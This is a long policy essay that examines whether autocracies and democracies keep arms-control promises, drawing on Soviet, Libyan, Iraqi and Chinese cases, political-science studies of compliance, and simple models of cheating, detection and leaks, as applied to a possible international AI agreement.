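In the joint statement of September 1992, Russia told Britain and the United States that it had already ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed the test site. It said it had also halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research funding by 30 percent. The Ministry of Defense had dissolved the department responsible for offensive work and created a new one for defense against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Valentin Yevstigneyev, the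 general who had run the old department, moved to a senior post in the new one.

All of this is consistent with either an honest conversion to defense or an offensive program that continued under a new name with half its staff, and no outsider got into the army's institutes to check. In a 1992 declaration to the treaty's other parties, Russia admitted that it had run an offensive program until March of that year, but British and American officials considered the declaration seriously incomplete.

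The officials therefore clearly evaded the order to disclose the weapons work, but it is less certain that they evaded the order to stop it. The State Department believes that they did, but it has published little evidence. Biopreparat's weapons work did end, but this may have been because its money had run out.

Russia in 1992 was also a poor example of an autocracy. It had an elected president, a hostile parliament and a lively press, and the state was nearly bankrupt. Yeltsin may have failed because he had so little control, but Mikhail Gorbachev still had the party and the KGB in May 1990, when Lev Zaikov sent him a misleading account of the program. Both leaders relied for information on the people they were supposed to control.

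### Libya gives up its equipment

Muammar Gaddafi's order to disarm had much quicker results. In January 2004, the month after he renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, an American aircraft flew about 25 tons of documents and equipment, including centrifuge parts, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In March, a ship carried away hundreds of tons more. Libyan workers crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs with bulldozers while international inspectors watched.

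Libya was an easy test. Few Libyans had built careers on its feeble nuclear program or believed in it strongly, and much of the equipment was still in its shipping crates. Foreigners also took the most important items out of the country, including centrifuges that went to Tennessee, so nobody had to trust Gaddafi's officials to keep them switched off.

Gaddafi's control over disarmament later worked against it. In November 2009 Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft collect its last highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in used reactor fuel. The fuel sat in transport casks at a lightly guarded site for a month. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told American diplomats that his father was unhappy with what Libya had received in return for disarming. The government relented, and the aircraft left with the uranium in December. Libya had no court or parliament that could have obstructed the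 agreement in 2003 or made Gaddafi honor it in 2009. If he also knew about the mustard-filled shells that Libya never declared, his people followed his order to hide them as faithfully as they followed his other orders.

### Why Saddam could not prove that he had disarmed

Iraq's case is the best documented because American forces captured the government's records in 2003, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. They show him ordering both weapons work and disarmament. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on the recordings and on CIA studies, cites the memoir of Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge program. According to Obeidi, Saddam ordered the program to resume immediately after the Gulf War, and his staff brought equipment out of hiding. When the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, Saddam instead ordered the destruction of his remaining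 weapons and of the evidence that they had existed.

Iraq's scientists advised declaring everything. In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer said that Hussein Kamel overruled them and insisted on admitting only what foreigners already knew. This left the government with thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that it had not declared. In the summer of 1991, government personnel, many of them from the security services, secretly burned the weapons, blew them up or poured the chemicals into the ground.

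The order to stop worked. American troops in Iraq later found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were mostly corroded leftovers from before 1991, not part of an active program. In the years before the 2003 invasion, some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons programs, and officials turned them down, saying the work would violate UN resolutions.

Iraq's destruction of its own weapons failed to satisfy the Security Council. The inspectors were trying to account for every rocket and warhead Iraq had ever made or bought, and they could not count those it had already blown up in the desert. The Iraqis had also destroyed most of the records. In 2004 the CIA concluded that this had left Baghdad "unable to provide convincing proof when it later tried to demonstrate compliance".

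Some of the surviving proof was incriminating. Officials hid papers showing that Iraq had used up or destroyed its Scud missile propellant, because the papers also showed that Iraq had secretly made its own oxidizer, an ingredient of the propellant. The government also could not convincingly explain how it had destroyed its biological weapons without implicating the security services, which had tested them on prisoners. When senior officials discussed what to admit, they often brought up the Nuremberg trials.

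*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) gives a name to the problem of how much a government should reveal after it has cheated and then stopped. Each new admission shows that its earlier statements were false, which makes other countries less willing to lift sanctions, but the sanctions also stay if it admits nothing.

### Orders that Saddam's officials did not follow

After Kamel defected in August 1995, Saddam's government ordered its staff to give the inspectors information without restrictions, but many did not. Braut-Hegghammer found records of ministers who spent hours pleading with their departments, telling them that the order was genuine and that there would be war if they disobeyed it. Some people hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall.

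Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons. He was not entirely sure himself, and in the records he and his colleagues repeatedly ask for confirmation that there were no active programs. Braut-Hegghammer thinks he was worried about what his scientists might be doing without permission. That fits better with the refusals they received than the other possible reading, which is that he asked because he wanted such programs.

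Economists and political scientists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The person who gives an order, the principal, cannot fully observe the agents who are supposed to carry it out, and the agents have their own interests. The problem may be worse in a personalist regime. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that personalist leaders weaken the state to concentrate power in their own hands. Saddam broke up Iraq's state apparatus into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled much of Libya's. These changes made a coup harder, but they also made it harder for the leader to find out what a laboratory was doing.

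*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. The CIA later assessed that major concealment efforts ended in 1995, and that the documents Iraq left for inspectors at Kamel's chicken farm were a real attempt to come clean, though Iraq presented them dishonestly. American officials took the documents as further proof of how much Iraq could hide. On this view, Saddam's order largely worked, but foreign governments failed to recognize that it had.

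The two accounts are compatible, because an order can have a large effect overall while dozens of people ignore it, and after years of lies a single hidden box of documents was enough to discredit the rest. However, the disobedience seems to follow a pattern. Saddam's staff destroyed weapons and hid evidence within weeks, but still resisted disclosure years later. Terror kept them quiet but did little to make them speak, because they had learned that talking to foreigners was dangerous, and many feared that an unpredictable ruler would punish them for a revelation even if he had authorized it.

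### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China is a much stronger state than Saddam's Iraq or Yeltsin's Russia. Its ban on cryptocurrency mining is a particularly relevant test because mining, like AI development, requires warehouses full of specialized chips that use a great deal of electricity. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins.

On May 21, 2021, a committee of the Chinese cabinet announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provinces acted within weeks. In June, Sichuan gave power companies a few days to cut off 26 suspected mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power. The figures below are its estimates, except the last, which Reuters took from the data firm Hashrate Index.

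| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | About 14% |

The figure of zero for China's share of the world's mining in July is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in another country appears to be in that country. Miners in China could hardly have shut down a fifth of the world's mining in July and rebuilt it by September. The researchers think many miners probably never stopped, hid behind foreign addresses during the crackdown, and became less careful once it had passed.

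The ban still had a large effect. The world's total mining power fell by about half between May and early July. Misleading internet addresses can't explain a drop that large, because anyone can estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. The biggest companies shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. No democracy has closed an industry of that size so quickly.

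The fall in China's share of Bitcoin mining from 44 percent to 14 percent overstates the ban's long-term effect, because total mining power grew roughly sixfold between May 2021 and October 2025. If the world's total in May 2021 was 100 units, China had 44 of them. By October 2025 the total was about 600 units, and China had about 84. China's illegal miners were therefore doing nearly twice as much computing as its legal miners had done just before the ban, so the ban did not hold. They probably did not need twice as much electricity, since newer machines are far more efficient.

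Perhaps Beijing lost interest in enforcing the ban on Bitcoin mining. A few hidden Bitcoin mines do not threaten the party, and Reuters reported that miners were using cheap surplus power in regions such as Xinjiang, where local governments had built more data centers than they could fill. The leadership would presumably try harder to enforce an AI agreement that it cared about. But companies would also have more to gain from breaking that agreement than Bitcoin miners do from breaking the ban, and local officials would have more reason to help them.

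### Local officials and weak regulators

One such official was Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. From 2017 he gave subsidies and electricity to a mining company that at times used about a tenth of the city's power. According to Chinese investigators, he had subordinates falsify statistics to hide this. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power. Beijing can punish a disobedient official far more severely than most democracies would, but it must first discover the disobedience, which took about four years in Xiao's case.

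Local governments also evaded the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013. The central government had long promoted local leaders who delivered economic growth, and closing a steel mill reduced growth. In the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong, officials understated emissions, interfered with monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement.

Beijing responded by sending inspection teams that bypassed local governments and reported to the center. The campaign then made progress, and average fine-particle levels in the capital fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017, but the evasion continued. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, people working for the head of the environmental bureau tampered with air monitors about a hundred times in the year to March 2018. In 2021 the environment minister had to make a surprise visit to Tangshan, in Hebei, to learn whether steel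 mills were obeying a government order to make temporary cuts. He found four ignoring the order and faking their records.

Regulators might do this checking routinely, but in China they have often lacked the authority. The country set up a separate electricity regulator in 2003, left the main powers over prices and investment with the state planning agency, and abolished the regulator ten years later. In the Ant case, the securities regulator had approved the listing less than two weeks before the authorities suspended it. The case shows that the leadership can stop a company quickly, but also that a regulator's decision stands only as long as the leadership wants it to. That would be a weakness if a treaty depended on the regulator to tell a politically favored AI company to stop.

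A ruler cannot rely on companies' internal controls to enforce a ban. Pinduoduo, a large Chinese online retailer, used its app to exploit flaws in Android phones and spy on users and competitors, despite China's strict privacy law. Outside security researchers, rather than regulators, exposed this in 2023.

Civil nuclear power has a better record. China has a limited number of reactors, state companies run them, national agencies supervise them directly, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some facilities. The central government can track several dozen large sites much more easily than thousands of small ones. How well it could enforce a limit on AI would therefore depend partly on how many sites can do the banned work.

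Whether a ban holds would also depend on whether bad news reaches the ruler. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* mentions the Chernobyl disaster and predicts that an official who noticed a problem would ignore it or patch it over to avoid being known as a troublemaker. A worried employee of a Chinese AI company would have to tell the Communist Party in private and hope that the right person wanted to know, because the state has often punished people for publicizing true warnings.

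### What control is worth to a treaty partner

The evidence supports a narrower version of the argument from control: a ruler can quickly stop any laboratory the leadership knows about and keeps watching. This power is still valuable because the largest AI developers are well-known companies, and a government that could halt all of them in a week would remove the most important part of the danger. Democracies can't count on perfect obedience either, as the CIA's forgotten toxins showed.

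The power that lets a ruler enforce a ban is at least as useful for cheating, as the Soviet program showed. An order to cheat may even be easier to enforce, because it requires silence and frightened people stay silent anyway, while complying with a treaty eventually requires someone to open the files and answer a foreigner's questions. A ruler's firm control of the country's laboratories is therefore little evidence of whether they have been ordered to comply or to cheat.

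Weak control at home also makes violations harder to interpret. If inspectors found a hidden data center in a Chinese province, it might belong to a secret state program, or to a company and a local official who were deceiving Beijing as Xiao did. The government would probably blame the locals, and it might be telling the truth. Iraq was lying in 1991 when its embassy in Vienna suggested that scientists had done some nuclear work on their own. A government that boasts of its control will find it harder to convince other countries that a violation happened without its knowledge.

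A partner can protect itself against some of this by paying attention to how a ruler ends a program. Gaddafi's men destroyed their weapons in front of inspectors or put the equipment on a foreign ship. Saddam's men destroyed theirs about as thoroughly, but the only witnesses worked for Saddam.

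## What holds governments to their promises abroad

Other governments want to know whether a ruler could make people at home obey an agreement and what would happen to a ruler who broke it. Many political scientists think democratic leaders face stronger consequences, because voters, legislators and reporters can hold them to account for a broken promise. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes this accountability as the source of a "democratic advantage", in which democracies' foreign policies stay fairly stable, adversaries believe their signals, and allies can rely on their commitments.

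### Voters, legislators and reporters

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon described *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. A president who threatens war and then does nothing looks weak or incompetent, and voters may choose someone else. Since presidents know this, they have reason to avoid threats they don't mean, which gives adversaries reason to believe the threats they do make. Other scholars have extended the idea to promises, arguing that a leader who publicly signs a treaty and then breaks it should suffer similar damage.

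Voters will punish a breach only if they find out about it and object to it. Most Weimar politicians did not object when Germany's secret rearmament became public.

Party loyalty also protects leaders. Before the 2024 presidential election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with a foreign adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy when their own party's president chose it and disapprove of the same policy when the other party's president did. The scenarios did not involve broken treaties, but a president whose supporters will defend either keeping or breaking a treaty has less to fear from breaking it.

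Even when voters pay no attention, legislatures and courts can hold a leader to a promise because the leader needs their consent or money. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defenses. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed what officials had told the Senate in 1972 and concluded that the new reading was wrong. Congress then limited funding to tests that fit the traditional reading. The Soviet Union was meanwhile violating the same treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and no Soviet legislator could cut off the money. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989, six years after American satellites had found the radar.

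The third mechanism is exposure. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a study of who seeks nuclear weapons, mentions the argument that openness makes it harder for weapons officials in a democracy to create a "strategic enclave", a protected group that works without outside supervision. But *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) points out that nuclear weapons programs are unusually secret even in democracies. In 1969, members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. The evidence that reporters and whistleblowers deter breaches comes mostly from individual cases, such as the CIA's toxins and Weimar's aircraft, both of which stayed secret for years.

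### Autocrats who answer to a party or an army

The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied to Fearon's followers that people other than voters can remove a leader. Party bosses or generals can punish an autocrat if they can plot without the leader's police catching them and expect to keep their own positions afterward. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

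The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions. The officials who removed Khrushchev first secured the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. The officers who ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 removed three of their own leaders. In a personalist regime such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the leader controls the police and fills the top offices with relatives and followers who would lose power if he did.

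Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a government's threats are credible, its targets should give way more often instead of answering with force. After allowing for differences such as military strength, she estimated that targets answered with force about 27 percent of the time when the threat came from a democracy or a single-party autocracy. The figure was 37 percent for military regimes, 44 percent for new democracies and 48 percent for personalist regimes.

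This is good evidence that some autocrats can make credible threats, but weaker evidence about treaties, because party elites enforce only the promises they care about. The Politburo could have removed Brezhnev for breaking the bioweapons ban, but its members had let the program go ahead. They had good reason to be angry at a leader who let the Americans humiliate him in a crisis, but hardly any to object to a violation that nobody abroad had noticed.

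Alexandros Tokhi's *When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?* (2014) argues that an autocracy is more likely to keep weapons treaties when several factions share power and some of them earn their living from foreign trade, because sanctions would hurt those factions. Iran, his main example, mostly followed the nuclear rules from late 2003 to 2005, when pro-trade factions led its nuclear policy. Its compliance worsened under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, whose allies preferred economic self-sufficiency, and improved again when the pro-trade factions regained influence in 2013. By then sanctions were also hurting Iran more and had strengthened these factions, so it is hard to separate the factions' effect on compliance from that of the sanctions.

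### How democracies leave

Elections are supposed to make leaders keep their promises, but they also bring in leaders who dislike the previous government's promises. The United States has openly left three important arms agreements since 2001.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did six months later. The treaty did not allow the defenses he wanted against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but Bush did not ask its permission to leave. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Neither Congress nor the courts stopped Bush from ending the treaty, although Congress had earlier stopped Reagan from interpreting it more loosely.

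Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty. Myrick describes how the agreement became a partisan issue before the 2016 Republican primaries. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could easily reverse any deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing its limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year.

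Myrick thinks polarization has pushed presidents toward executive agreements, which need no Senate vote and are easier for successors to abandon. Senate approval may help an agreement last but does not guarantee it will. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty 30 years after the Senate approved it, and left the Iran deal, which the Senate never approved, in less than three years.

The third case began with an alleged secret breach of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

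Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained the alleged method in 2018. The treaty let a country test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

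Russia said its 9M729 missile could fly only 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defense launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The NATO allies endorsed the American finding against Russia in December 2018, though the governments published little of the evidence. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. The reported range supports the American accusation, although Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

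The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. It also left because of China, which had built many missiles of the banned type and was not bound by the treaty. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. American officials said Russia had first tested a banned missile in the late 2000s. If they were right, Russia had benefited from American restraint for about a decade.

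Governments also face consequences for leaving a treaty openly. Using records of all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that after a government withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer new agreements with it. A government that cheats in secret avoids this loss until someone catches it.

Autocracies can also withdraw from treaties openly, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Democratic leaders may be drawn to open withdrawal partly because a large secret breach would be hard to manage. If so, the institutions that discourage them from cheating also make them more likely to withdraw.

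### Who tries to build the bomb

Researchers have tested the effect of regime type most thoroughly for nuclear weapons. Until about 2010, most thought it hardly mattered. Way and Weeks list several statistical studies that found no clear difference between democracies and autocracies, including two that Way wrote with other colleagues. Matthew Kroenig, however, found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because the weapons are popular with voters in some countries.

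Way and Weeks suspected that the earlier researchers had mixed two kinds of autocracy. They argue that personalist rulers have special reasons to want a nuclear bomb. These rulers fear that foreigners will overthrow them, but a strong army might do so too. A nuclear program offers protection from abroad without giving more power to generals. These rulers also have no party or legislature to object to the expense or to the sanctions that may follow.

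To test this, Way and Weeks looked at almost every country in each year from 1946 to 2009 and recorded whether it was trying to get nuclear weapons. They dropped a country from the data once it had the weapons. For most of the period, they identified personalist regimes with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether experts considered the country's top party committee a rubber stamp. Scholars disagree about when some weapons programs began, so Way and Weeks ran every test with two sets of dates.

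With one set of dates, personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years in power, against 2.1 percent for all other governments. With the other set, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent. Way and Weeks then adjusted for wealth, national power and the number of neighboring countries, and left out economies too small to support a program. After that, a personalist regime had about five times the odds of seeking nuclear weapons with the first set of dates and six times with the second. If another government had a 2 percent chance in a given year, a personalist regime with five times the odds would have a chance of about 9 percent.

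Other autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies. The estimates put their odds at one and a half to nearly two times those of democracies. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real.

Part of the gap might reflect incompetence, since a program that keeps failing adds more years to the personalist total. Libya never succeeded, but it counts as seeking the bomb in every year from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also ran a test that counted only the start of each program. Personalist regimes were still about two and a half to three times as likely to start one in a given year. This result is less certain because it depends on only 15 or 17 starts, and some versions of the test were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

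Way and Weeks also criticize how earlier studies controlled for other influences. If personalist rulers start more conflicts, and conflict makes a country want nuclear weapons, then comparing only countries with the same history of conflict hides part of the effect of personalist rule. Way and Weeks therefore left such factors out of their main tests. Personalist rule mattered just as much when they put these factors back, so their main improvement on earlier studies was probably dividing autocracies into types. The 2014 published version reaches the same conclusion.

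Leaders may matter more than their institutions. Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were 542 percent more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, after controlling for regime type. They think rebels learn how easily a government can fall, distrust foreign protectors and get used to taking risks. Their examples include the personalist ruler Mao Zedong and Charles de Gaulle, who led a democracy. Rebels who win power may often become personalist rulers, so some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to the regime could be due to the leader's background.

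### Alliances and compliance

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether elections make democracies unreliable. They studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001 and identified when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. Such a change was associated with breaking an alliance before its scheduled end in autocracies, but had no effect on the probability of this in democracies.

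Research offers a serious answer to the worry that a democracy's promises last only until the next election. In 2004, the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies may be less reliable allies. But Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies kept steadier policies than autocracies on UN votes and economic sanctions when new groups came to power. On trade, both tended to change course.

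None of this research settles how a democracy would treat an arms agreement with a rival. Allies usually have supporters in both parties, but a deal with an adversary gives the opposition something to attack, as Obama's deal with Iran did. The finding about autocracies may not apply well to China either. The Communist Party stays in power when its leader changes, so a new leader would probably not count as having a new group of supporters.

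Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared types of autocracy using a large collection of events from news reports between 1990 and 2004. They found that single-party autocracies were more cooperative than personalist ones. They attributed this to features that single-party states share with democracies: leaders who answer to others, policies that are harder to change, and somewhat greater openness.

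In *Can You Trust a Dictator*, Chyzh (2014) studied whether governments sign international agreements and then comply with them. In one kind of autocracy, which she calls "bossism", a single leader dominates a ruling party. These bosses signed more agreements than democracies and complied with fewer of them. Other autocracies differed little from democracies or not at all. Governments of every type were more willing to sign with a boss and less likely to keep the agreement afterward. A boss's poor record may therefore be partly a response to partners who break their own promises.

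Tokhi's work comes closest to addressing secret weapons, because he measured how well Middle Eastern governments complied with the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. For autocracies whose institutions had limited the ruler for at least 35 years, he estimated a 70 percent probability of compliance. For regimes with few limits on the ruler, it was 46 percent under the chemical and biological treaties, and the gap was wider under the nuclear one. The 46 percent figure is presumably low partly because it counts lesser failures as well as secret arsenals. The region has few countries, and several were at war or under threat of it, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

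### What the studies count

The researchers measured different things, and only some of them resemble a secret breach of an arms treaty.

| Study | Outcome | Difference from a secret treaty breach |
|---|---|---|
| Way and Weeks | Seeking nuclear weapons | Often broke no promise |
| Leeds and colleagues | Ending an alliance early | Usually visible to the ally |
| Mattes and Rodríguez | Cooperative acts in the news | No promise needed |
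| Chyzh | Signing agreements and complying | Covers agreements in general |
| Tokhi | Compliance with weapons treaties | Close, but only for known breaches |

Most countries that sought nuclear weapons had not ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty when they began. One of the two lists of dates used by Way and Weeks contains 17 countries that began after 1945, and only Iraq and Iran had already ratified the treaty. The other 15 include Britain and France, which started before the treaty existed, and Pakistan, which never joined it. Way and Weeks classify Iraq as personalist and Iran as not, so these two cases cannot show which kind of autocracy is more likely to begin a program in breach of the treaty. Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan joined the treaty later and continued their programs for a time, but including them still gives only six cases.

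Undetected breaches distort these studies too, because a hidden program looks like compliance. In 1978, a researcher measuring compliance with the bioweapons ban would have counted the Soviet Union as evidence that autocracies with a functioning party leadership comply. The first version of the list with 17 starts, published in 2004, left out Egypt's nuclear effort of 1965 to 1974, which the compilers added later.

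These errors could exaggerate the difference between personalist regimes and other autocracies. A badly run program that drags on for 30 years and buys its equipment from smugglers gives foreigners many chances to notice it. A disciplined party with competent ministries might hide the same work, and its country would then appear in the data as having kept its word. The data could also understate the difference, since outsiders know very little about some personalist states.

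### Which kind of autocracy China is

If the studies are right about personalist rule, other governments need to know whether Xi Jinping is a personalist leader. Way and Weeks classify China as personalist under Mao but not under Jiang Zemin, who led the party from 1989 to 2002. They also say modern China's large professional bureaucracy can block some important decisions. They wrote this in January 2012, ten months before Xi became party leader.

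Several events since then support the view that China has become personalist. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidency's two-term limit. Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the party's top committee with his allies. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior military officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces. Some economists now group Xi with Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed the checks on their power. On this view China fits Chyzh's description of a boss, the one type she found less likely than democracies to comply.

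The opposing view is that Xi dominates the party but has not replaced it. The party has about 100 million members, holds its congresses on schedule and still promotes most officials through a regular system. Xi has not put his relatives in high office or named one of them as his heir, as the Kims did in North Korea. China also exports so much that sanctions would hurt many of its officials and companies. Tokhi's argument implies that they would push the government to comply if they have any influence over the decision.

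Xi's government gets mixed results on the eight questions that Way and Weeks used to identify personalist regimes. Outsiders would probably agree that Xi controls the security forces and chose most of the Politburo, which are both signs of personalist rule. The answer to the question about a family successor counts against that classification. Whether he has overturned the normal military hierarchy is debatable, since the government describes the removal of his generals as a campaign against corruption. Foreigners can answer the most important question, whether the Politburo is a rubber stamp, only by guessing what its members say in private.

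Limits on a ruler don't guarantee that a government will keep its agreements. The Soviet party leadership could remove its leader, and it still chose to break the bioweapons ban. China's limits on its ruler also might not last. Tokhi found the best compliance where such limits had survived for at least 35 years, but China's presidential term limit was 36 years old when Xi had it abolished.

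## When secret cheating pays

Limits on a ruler make a secret breach less attractive only if they change what the people in charge expect to gain or lose from it. A simple model separates these expectations. It compares a secret breach with keeping the agreement, which counts as zero:

- G is the gain from a breach that nobody detects.
- L is the loss if other governments catch it.
- p is the chance that they catch it in time, before the cheater has secured the gain.
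- h is the harm that the breach does to the cheater, whether or not anyone finds out.

On average, the breach is worth (1 − p)G − pL − h. Cheating is therefore worthwhile when p is less than (G − h)/(G + L). The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody can measure these quantities for a real government.

| Situation | G | L | h | Cheating pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and punishment are equal | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
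| The breach also harms the cheater | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Punishment is mild | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the last case, even inspectors who caught four out of five breaches would not deter a government that reasoned this way. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should aim to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. In the model, a heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection, and vice versa.

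Regime type may affect every term. Way and Weeks's argument about nuclear weapons implies a larger G for personalist rulers. An autocrat can lower p by silencing insiders, but foreign intelligence services may raise it again by watching the country closely.

The effect on L is less clear. A democratic leader may lose votes or money from the legislature, while an autocrat may lose nothing at home, or everything if the party turns against him. L also depends on how other governments treat a state that complies. Saddam Hussein expected the United States to keep working for his overthrow whatever he did, so he had less to lose by not cooperating. Mikhail Gorbachev received a private protest in 1990 and kept negotiating with the same governments, which suggests a very small L.

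The model treats a government as one person weighing consequences, but the Soviet decision did not look like that. For Yuri Ovchinnikov and his colleagues, G included research money, and any sanctions would have mostly hurt other people. A breach can benefit the officials who propose it even if it leaves their country worse off.

### Catching a breach in time

The first senior defector revealed the Soviet program about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, too late to count as "in time". For AI, cheating might have to be detected within months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two rival countries pause AI development while one is six months ahead. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if they race. The gain from cheating is 0.7 and the loss from getting caught is 1.5, so cheating is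 worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is below 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Only a one-in-three chance of detection is needed to deter cheating, because a government gains little more by cheating than by cooperating and loses a lot if it is caught. But a government that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example costs more than three times what either country would be willing to pay.

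The monitoring requirement also grows during the pause. Countries keep adding *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. In Gan's calculation, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival if it began cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. Monitoring that had a 32 percent chance of catching the first project in time would have a 17 percent chance of catching the second. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to either country. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast, but the requirement seems likely to grow during any pause in which countries keep adding chips.

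In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar effect in a model of two competing AI firms. The longer a firm can hide its newest capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding that both will go slowly. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

But faster detection does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of two firms, each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. When the firms in the model trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early stop, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Very fast detection makes an early stop possible again.

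### The arithmetic of leaks

Insiders can expose a breach that satellites and inspectors miss. Suppose n people know the secret and each has a chance r of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all stay quiet that year is (1 − r)^n, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If r is 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance of exposure is about 10 percent with 1,000 people and 95 percent with 30,000.

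In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used a similar calculation to argue that a faked moon landing would have come to light quickly. He estimated r from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, faulty forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million per year.

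Grimes meant these as minimum rates. For the surveillance program he counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 employees, although far fewer must have known about it, and counting more people lowers the estimated rate. But he used only secrets that came out, which raises the estimates. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called his input values "completely unsupportable". The rates are at best a rough guide to the United States, and none comes from an autocracy.

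The Soviet program shows that rates in an autocracy can be far lower than these. If all of its roughly 65,000 workers had known the truth and r had been 1 in 10,000, the secret would almost certainly have come out within a year, but it lasted about 15 years.

Compartmentation alone could account for much of the difference. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for offensive work. If the same share applied to the whole program, about 460 people knew enough to expose it. Even with r at 1 in 10,000, the secret would then have had a 50 percent chance of lasting 15 years. If fear also cut r to a tenth of that, the chance would rise to 93 percent.

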